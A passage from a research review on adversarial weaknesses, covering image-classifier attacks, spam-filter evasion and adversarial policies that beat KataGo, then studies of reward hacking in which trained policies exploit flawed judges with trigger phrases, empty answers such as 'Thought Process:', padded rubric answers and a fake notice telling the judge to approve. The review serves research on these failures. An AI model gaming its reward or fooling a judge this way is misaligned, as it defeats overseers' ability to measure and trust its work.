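This account fits real image classifiers less well. Stevinson and colleagues gave networks an artificially narrow layer and compared the overlaps there with how attacks on one class affected the others. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 for the narrowest layer and 0.16 for one with as many dimensions as classes. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though it needn't be the only cause. Superposition is also compatible with the fragile-features explanation. Gorton and Lewis found less superposition in networks after adversarial training, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes this to the networks dropping their fragile features, which leaves fewer features to represent.

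Other researchers ask why training doesn't find a classifier without these weaknesses. People seem to classify photos without them, so such a classifier probably exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, attribute these weaknesses to a shortage of data. In their example, each of two classes is a cloud of normally distributed points in d dimensions. One example is enough to learn to tell the clouds apart, but learning a classifier that also resists small changes to the points takes a number of examples that grows as √d.

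Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubt that a lack of data is the main obstacle to robust classifiers. They prove that if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify it, given standard assumptions about the data and unlimited computing time. They also construct a task where computing time is the obstacle. A simple method learns the task quickly, but any algorithm that works from statistical averages over the data, as most common training methods do, needs exponentially many steps to learn it robustly. The proof relies on no unproven conjecture, but the task is artificial, and nobody has shown that classifying photos is like it.

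Neither result determines which errors a classifier will make, so neither predicts transfer unless classifiers that face the same limits also learn the same shortcuts. The results do differ on whether more photos would help, because enough photos should fix a shortage of data but no number of them would remove a computational barrier.

### Spam filters

Spammers were searching for classifiers' errors long before researchers altered a photo of a panda to fool an image classifier. A typical spam filter of the early 2000s, naive Bayes, gave each word a weight based on how much more often it appeared in spam than in legitimate mail, then added up the weights in a message. Suppose the filter blocks any message that scores above 3, and a message scores 5. Adding three words worth −1 each lowers the score to 2, so the filter delivers the message. This report counts that as a false positive, although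 the spam literature usually calls it a false negative. The weights don't depend on the rest of the message, so the same three words take 3 points off any other spam too.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that such classifiers could degrade rapidly after deployment, and that engineers could only keep rebuilding them by hand. The researchers treated filtering as a game and designed a filter to do as well as possible against a spammer's best response. In their experiments, it greatly outperformed a standard filter.

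That design assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek dropped this assumption in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to beat it. They assigned a penalty to each change to a message, since a spammer wants to keep as much of the sales pitch as possible. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, published the same year, they compared passive attacks, which add words without feedback from the filter, with active attacks, which use feedback.

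Adding words to spam blindly works about as badly as adding random noise. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that Lowd and Meek found random or common words ineffective against a naive Bayes filter. Most words in a dictionary rarely appear in legitimate mail, so adding them doesn't lower a message's spam score. The useful words are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, and a spammer who can see which messages get through the filter can look for them.

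Virus Bulletin also describes a countermeasure in which the filter treats common words as neutral and relies on words in a particular person's vocabulary that an outsider couldn't easily guess. A word that works on one inbox may then not transfer to another.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether a system much more capable than the crude spam filters of that era still has errors that are easy to find. Go programs have played far better than any human for years, and they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

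In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

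So they trained another attacker against the patched program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, enough to be much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Even amateurs beat the attacker, and its training took only 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

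This attack transferred to other Go programs. The unmodified attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker plans its moves assuming that its opponent is KataGo. The idea behind the attack transferred much better. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have since used it to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and further programs.

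Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. Good players don't normally build such positions, so almost no ordinary games contained the trigger.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a version that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, for about half as long as its original training. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

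*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was the developer's continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. The third was replacing KataGo's neural network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, in case the original design was at fault.

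| Defense | Earlier attackers | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | The original attacker never won | A ring attack won 56% at 65,536 positions per move; a new trick without a ring won 91% at 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Won a few percent of games at most search levels | The final attacker won 42% at 65,536 positions per move; a separately trained one won 81% at 512 |
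| Transformer network | The original attacker won 2.5% at 512 positions per move | A retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. But it needed less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program it beat. KataGo learned to handle only the rings it had practiced on, even though the new rings look much like the old ones to a human and are just as easy for a human to handle.

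Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is that KataGo learns by playing itself, so it may never explore the positions it evaluates incorrectly. They still see some hope for the defender because defending against a known attack takes little computation. In the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defenses. A developer with a faster way to generate varied attacks might eventually train the system to resist all of them, but no one has yet shown this for Go.

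### Has scale made classifiers robust?

Larger image models make fewer errors on altered photos. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. The rate falls from nearly 50% for ResNet50, a small, old network, to below 15% for DINOv2-G, a very large one. Differences in training method seem to matter less than size.

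However, that average includes random perturbations and common image corruptions, which aren't aimed at the weaknesses of the model under test. A model can improve a lot on those while its nearest error stays almost as close. In the flat-wall formula, cutting the error rate under noise from 1% to 0.1% moves the nearest error only from 2.33σ to 3.09σ away. The trend with size is therefore weak evidence about what a directed search would find.

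Directed attacks on photos were still very effective when *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reviewed the defenses. A classifier with one of the best defenses labelled 74% of clean ImageNet photos correctly, but only 43% after an attacker had made small changes to them. Two years later, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues wrote that resistance to small changes was still largely unsolved after a decade of work, even though they regard it as a toy problem.

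They expect language models to be harder to secure than image classifiers. A defender of an image classifier can at least state the goal, which is that no change below a certain size should alter the label. An attacker of a language model can send any text, so defenders have no agreed set of inputs to protect. Automated search for attacks is harder with text, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. But this gave defenders only limited protection, because in 2025 people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. They used role play, long conversations and other tricks that are hard to express as a formula.

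## What happens when a model is trained against a judge that errs?

Spammers and the researchers who attacked KataGo were looking for mistakes. A training algorithm can find a judge's mistakes when nobody wants it to, because it reinforces whatever the judge approves. The usual procedure repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. The judge gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it doesn't.
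3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the group's average.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the judge has something to check against, such as an answer key or a set of programming tests. In a popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the advantage of an answer with reward r is

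A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. If the judge accepts two answers out of eight, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each accepted answer gets +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from that question.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the judge's errors are random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance of approval. The average reward of a right answer is then 1 minus the false negative rate, and the average reward of a wrong answer is the false positive rate. Subtracting the group's average shifts both by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same:

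J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

Statisticians know J as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a coin flip and negative for a judge that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a J of 0.7.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to training. Let p be the share of the policy's answers to a question that are wrong, η the size of the training steps, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In their simplest model, p changes at the rate

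dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

Only J can be negative here, so its sign decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, p only drifts by chance, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. On this theory, random errors in a judge that is better than a coin flip cost time but don't change where training ends up. (The formula also gives no change when p is exactly 1, since a policy that never gets a question right has nothing to reinforce.)

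The delay can be longer than J suggests, because wrong approvals also raise σ. With the 20% and 10% error rates above, the formula gives 70% of normal speed on a question that the policy answers correctly half the time. On a question that it answers correctly 5% of the time, wrong approvals outnumber correct ones by about four to one, and the speed falls to 36% of normal.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They flipped the verdicts of a test suite at random and trained for 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

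| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction changes at zero, as predicted, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. The fall at −0.1 is also much faster than the formula suggests. Rad and colleagues think the failing model may have written overlong answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, pushing J down further.

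False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. The formula predicts this for the start of training, when most answers are wrong. For a question that the policy gets wrong 87% of the time, J/σ is 1.6 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.7 if they are all false positives. (The difference is smaller in groups of eight, which is what the experiment used.)

With a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point, the theory no longer predicts that wrong answers vanish. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point closer to the start, so training for longer won't make up for a noisy judge.

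### How much random noise has training tolerated?

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the verdicts on a random share of them, rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones on those problems. With 40% of questions reversed, J is 0.2 on average. The model's score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, still rose from about 5% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the verdicts were correct. Training failed when 50% of questions were reversed, which makes J zero.

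Other models tolerate much less. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning. They think even Qwen's wrong answers usually contain good reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds a similar split when some of the labels behind the rewards are wrong. In most settings, 30% wrong labels did little harm. Qwen models still improved on maths and science at 70%, but Llama on the same subjects and Qwen on graph problems were already doing worse at 50%. Llama's rewards on the maths training questions rose about equally fast however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers. Errors like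 these are random but fixed, so a policy that is trained on the same questions repeatedly can learn them one at a time.

The effect of noise also depends on whether it flips single verdicts or all the verdicts in a group of answers to the same question. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, found that flipping single verdicts was worse. Flipping 10% of them lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best score within 2 points of the run without noise. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, argue that flipping single verdicts would only slow training. The advantage formula suggests why single flips do more harm. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, flipping the whole group still gives eight equal rewards, so every advantage is zero. If each verdict flips with a 10% chance, 57% of such groups contain at least one approval,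 and a lone approved answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. These advantages push the model in no consistent direction, but they add a lot of noise.

In another study from the same review, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, but left out clipping, a common limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

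Results with Qwen models need some caution. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, for which J is zero. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so in only 3.8%. Another is that clipping amplifies a habit the model already had, such as reasoning in code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains from random rewards on some other reasoning tasks and concludes that contamination can't fully explain the effect. It argues that how well the model already fits the task matters more.

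Random rewards did not improve the Qwen model that Lv and colleagues trained, so this effect can't explain why the model tolerated 40% noise. Still, how much noise a model tolerates seems to depend heavily on what it could do before training, which J doesn't measure.

### Injecting errors that a policy can learn

Lv and colleagues also tried a judge that rewarded phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", without checking the answer. It looked for 40 phrases and added 0.025 to the reward for each one, up to a maximum of 1. The model's MATH-500 score rose to 70.21%, almost as high as with a correct judge, but then fell because the model had learned to revisit its own reasoning repeatedly until it reached the length limit before giving an answer. A penalty for repetition didn't stop this, because each pass approached the problem from a new angle. This is reward hacking,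 in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

Egashira and colleagues studied such errors much more systematically. They chose a task where they could always tell right answers from wrong ones: sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. At each of 500 steps, the model gave four answers to each of 64 new questions, and a checker with one deliberate flaw graded them. Before training, the two models got about 21% and 16% of such sums right. The table shows their accuracy after training.

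| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
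| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The outcomes fall into three kinds. In a delay, true accuracy lags behind that of a normal run but ends up close to it. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls well below the normal level. In a collapse, it falls. Random errors mostly caused delays, although OLMo hadn't fully caught up by the end of training.

Systematic false negatives also delayed learning without preventing it, even when they were extreme. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words in its answers, which confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy gains nothing from a false negative, so it learns to avoid whatever triggers it if it can. If it can't, as when the checker rejects every answer on some subject,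 it learns nothing about that subject.

Systematic false positives were the dangerous errors. The checker that accepted near misses soon gave nearly every answer a reward of 1, so all the advantages became zero and learning stopped.

### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

The checker treated the two words identically, but the models used them differently. When the trigger was "Certainly", they opened with the word and then did the arithmetic as usual, mostly correctly. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. They had learned the whole style of answer that the word usually belongs to, rather than just inserting the word into a normal answer.

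J can't explain this collapse. Neither checker rejected a right answer, so J was 1 minus the false positive rate and couldn't fall below zero. The derivation of J assumed that all wrong answers have the same chance of approval, but here that chance depended on a word.

An invented example shows how badly J can mislead. Suppose 5% of a policy's initial answers contain code and are all wrong, while the rest are ordinary attempts that are right 21% of the time. A checker with the "python" flaw then has a false positive rate of only 6% and a J of 0.94, which looks excellent. But the checker rewards code every time and ordinary attempts only about a fifth of the time. Training therefore moves the policy toward code, which it can produce reliably, unlike right answers.

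To predict which triggers would cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that a correct checker would give the answers containing it. If one answer in a group of four is right, a correct checker gives it +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. A trigger that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.58 in that group. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average.

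They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. These four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

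When a judge falsely rewards a common phrase that tends to appear in bad answers, training collapses. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up copying out its instructions, which contain that phrase, instead of answering. If the phrase tends to appear in good answers, training plateaus, even when the phrase is fairly rare, because training on correct verdicts also makes it more common. A rare phrase that tends to appear in bad answers does almost no harm. The model rewarded for "let me verify" stopped writing it before the false rewards could make it common, and then learned normally.

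All the phrases in this test appeared in 5% to 15% of answers at the start, so the test doesn't show what happens with a trigger that appears in one in 10,000 answers. A trigger that the policy never produces can't do harm during training. Another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python", and the flaw had no effect on it.

Egashira and colleagues also cut the near-miss checker's range of acceptable answers in half, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. This narrower checker made strictly fewer errors at the start, yet training against it ended worse, especially for OLMo. Suppose the right answer is 100. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, it rewards imprecise answers, but a policy that can't calculate exactly should still aim for 100, since that leaves the most room for error on both sides. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the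 safest target is 105, so training teaches the policy to answer too high.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

In further runs, the flaw worked only sometimes. When "python" triggered a false approval 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't fully collapse. The Qwen model started to fail and then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model learned to exploit the flaw, and training was close to normal.

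A likely reason is that code that earns a reward half the time is the better choice only until the policy's ordinary answers are right more than half the time. But a customer making a false refund claim has no honest way to get the $200, so a photo of a torn box that works half the time is still the best option. A flaw that does little harm in training may therefore still be worth money to someone who cheats.

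Some flaws were hard to exploit even though exploiting them always worked. When the checker accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths, the false positive rate usually stayed below 30%, and training was only delayed. The exception was a range around 300 tokens, about the length the model's answers reached in normal training. Flaws can also interact. One checker rejected answers in English and accepted non-English answers containing "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from writing "Certainly", and its training was only delayed, whereas OLMo collapsed completely.

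The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters. But they come from one artificial task in which the researchers chose the judge's flaws, whereas real judges have many flaws at once and nobody has a list of them.

### A collapse that nobody planned

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a real case they found by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions collected from the web. The judge, a much larger model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the smaller model's answer matched it.

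During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Afterwards, Zhao and colleagues gave it 5,000 new questions. On 94.26% of them, its entire answer was "Thought Process:", and on another 3% it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge approved about 90% of these empty answers.

This judge would have passed an ordinary test, since it was right 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a benchmark of answers with human-checked labels. But a benchmark of normal answers contains few that consist of two words and a colon. The phrase is a natural way for a language model to begin an answer, so the policy only had to learn to stop there. It moved far from its starting point despite a small KL penalty in training.

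This looks like the "python" collapse with a trigger that works about 90% of the time. A small model can't answer 90% of varied web questions correctly, so its ordinary answers would probably never have matched the trigger's success rate. Zhao and colleagues describe only one collapsed run in detail, though, which doesn't show how often such collapses happen. Which flaws a policy finds in real judges, and how soon, is a separate question.

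### Does the structure of errors matter more than their rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. In each case, the error rate affects how large the damage is.

Errors that are systematic but out of the policy's control are a good test of this claim. If being systematic were enough to cause a collapse, they should cause one too, and so far they haven't. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, gaps in the programming tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed, and the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. In one of the three model families it shrank slightly, and in the other two it stayed flat. J was well above zero, so the theory predicts that the false positives should eventually die out, which these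 two families didn't show. A gap in one task's tests probably rewards a bug that is useless on other tasks, so the policy has no general habit to learn from it. (The tests weren't always at fault either. Only about half of the apparent false positives were real bugs.)

Zhu and Kang, also in the review, built wrong answer keys from the model's own mistakes. These errors depend on the question, which the policy can't choose. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points when every key came from a mistake, so the error rate is a good measure of this damage.

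Error rate is also a rough guide for comparing judges. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" scored above 92% on a similar test, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good judge.

The evidence is strong that a low average error rate before training can't rule out a collapse, since training can raise the share of inputs with the trigger (q in the refund formula). But the approval rate for those inputs (a) also matters a great deal. Lowering it from 100% to 50% was enough to turn the "python" collapse into nearly normal training, so it may decide whether the policy adopts the trigger.

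The evidence is also narrow, as Gupta and Joshi acknowledge. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results rest on a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. No study had yet trained a model on long tasks with tools while measuring the judge's errors, and no theory of exploitable errors corresponds to J for random ones.

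The reliance on Qwen may favor the review's main claim. Qwen models cope unusually well with random errors, at least in maths, and they may also be quicker to exploit systematic ones. In one experiment, researchers trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Two of the models, both Qwen, began to cheat within 100 steps. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that collapsed under 30% random noise, cheated little or not at all. Random errors could be the bigger problem for a model like that.

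## Which errors of real LLM judges get exploited, and how soon?

An engineer who doesn't have a list of an LLM judge's flaws needs a second opinion on the policy's answers to tell whether the policy is exploiting the judge. To predict which flaw the policy will exploit first, the engineer needs to know something about both the policy and the judge.

### The exploitation rate

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge credited. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training. On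 answers the model gave before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% in each field.

To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers every 25 training steps. They call a criterion newly credited if the judge credits it now but didn't 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is then

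(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

If the judge newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 9 of them, the exploitation rate is 45%. An ordinary error rate would also count the criteria on which nothing had changed.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
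| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things the panel found missing from the answers. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

The rate can rise because the policy gains more undeserved credit or because it has less deserved credit left to gain. The lack of deserved credit clearly played a part, since in the same medical run the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept rising. Some of the new credit may also be flicker, because a criterion counts as new if the judge credits it at step 50, misses it at step 75 and credits it again at step 100. Flicker makes up a larger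 share of the new credit once real learning slows.

Of the outcomes in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, this is closer to a plateau than a collapse. The pattern was the same on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The score of the policy trained on the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained on the strong judge ended at 0.316.

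The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with human experts on about 3,200 medical criteria, using a score that weights passes and fails equally. The unanimous panel scored 80.5, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. Because the strong judge matches the experts about as well as the panel does, the panel's mistakes may account for some of the 15–21% exploitation rate in the strong judge's medical run. The difference between the weak and strong judges is more convincing, although each setting had only one training run.

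### Three kinds of mistake

Across the four main runs, the judges gave undeserved credit 53,447 times by the panel's standard. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each case, and Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these into three kinds:

- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge settles for some of them, for example two symptoms when the rubric requires three.
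- **Reading between the lines (34.6%).** The judge credits a claim or a reason that the answer never states, because the rest of the answer seems to imply it.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related concept, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

These shares barely changed during training and were nearly the same in both subjects and with both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes. In the "python" runs, by contrast, one trigger came to dominate. If the policy had found a trick like that here, the kind of mistake it causes should have largely replaced the other two. The stable shares suggest that training multiplied the errors the judges were already making.

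Longer answers are a plausible cause of this. In the medical run with the weak judge, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length. An answer that touches on everything gives a lenient judge more chances to find something resembling what the rubric asks for. The three categories are broad, so a narrower habit could be hidden inside one of them. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a hand check before training could reveal which kinds of error will grow, but not how common they will become.

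### When the rubric is at fault

A policy can also score well by doing exactly what an incomplete rubric requires. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the trained and untrained policies in the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

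On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight is for including something, and only 8.6% is for being correct or avoiding something. A rubric's author can easily list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer might mislead.

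Much of this credit is correct under the rubric, but it is a systematic error relative to what the engineer wanted, and adding more material easily triggers it. A judge that applies the same rubric more accurately can't remove this error. Accuracy still helped somewhat, since in medicine, training on the weak judge lowered overall quality about twice as much as training on the stronger one. Rewriting the rubric during training might close some of the gaps.

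The comparison without the rubric was somewhat biased against long answers, because its instructions asked for a conciseness score and told the judges to count false claims. But the loss of factual correctness is a defect whatever length of answer a judge prefers. The two comparisons also conflicted less on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight covers correctness and things to avoid. There, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained policy on 57% of the questions where both comparisons produced a winner.

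### Predicting the first exploit

A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries the trick and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply these two rates and call the result exposure. It is essentially q·a from the refund formula, measured before any search begins. They state it as an expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per training step, and each of their steps has 256 answers:

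exposure = 256 × share of answers with the pattern × the judge's false positive rate on that pattern.

Two of their runs show why both factors matter. Both used the same judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which compared the policy's answer to a maths problem with the correct one. The judge could accept text that contained no answer. One such text claims that "advanced algorithms" have confirmed the answer, another states that the answer is correct and that a proof will follow, and a third imitates a system notice instructing the judge to approve.

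| Run | Pattern | Share of answers | Judge's false positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Boast | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| First | Promised proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| Second | Promised proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| Second | Fake notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

For the boast, the calculation is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33. In the first run, the policy exploited the boast first, although the promised proof fooled the judge more easily. In the second run, it exploited the promised proof first, although it initially produced the fake notice more often. In both runs, the first exploit took hold at step 60.

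The full experiment used 14 patterns, seven judges and a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Lyu and colleagues first measured the judges' false positive rates by submitting each pattern as the answer to 471 problems. They then fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy. A pattern's frequency therefore varied between runs, while its false positive rate with a given judge stayed the same. Because the researchers set how often the policy tried each pattern, the experiment tests cause and effect.

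A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false positive rate in 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. In five of these runs, it had neither the highest false positive rate nor the highest frequency.

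The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent successes. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs, each with its own starting policy and just two planted patterns, and recorded their predictions before training. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six. The table includes two of these runs.

The false positive rate alone was better at predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, it ranked the exploited one higher 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. A judge's overall accuracy did worse than chance, at 37.9%. For example, one judge, a fine-tuned version of another, was more accurate than the original on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone opening brace as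 the answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

Exposure also roughly predicts how soon a pattern will be exploited. The policy had usually collected a few hundred wrongly rewarded answers, between 234 and 804 in the main runs, before a pattern met the threshold for exploitation. The number of steps this took was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. For the boast, the fitted formula predicted 82 steps. All six two-pattern runs took 62% to 73% of the predicted time, which was within the range that Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance.

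### Hard questions and later takeovers

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight tries. Lyu and colleagues also ran the four main judges on easy problems, which the untrained policy solved five to seven times in eight. Of 12 matched pairs of runs, seven showed exploitation on the hard problems and none showed it on the easy ones.

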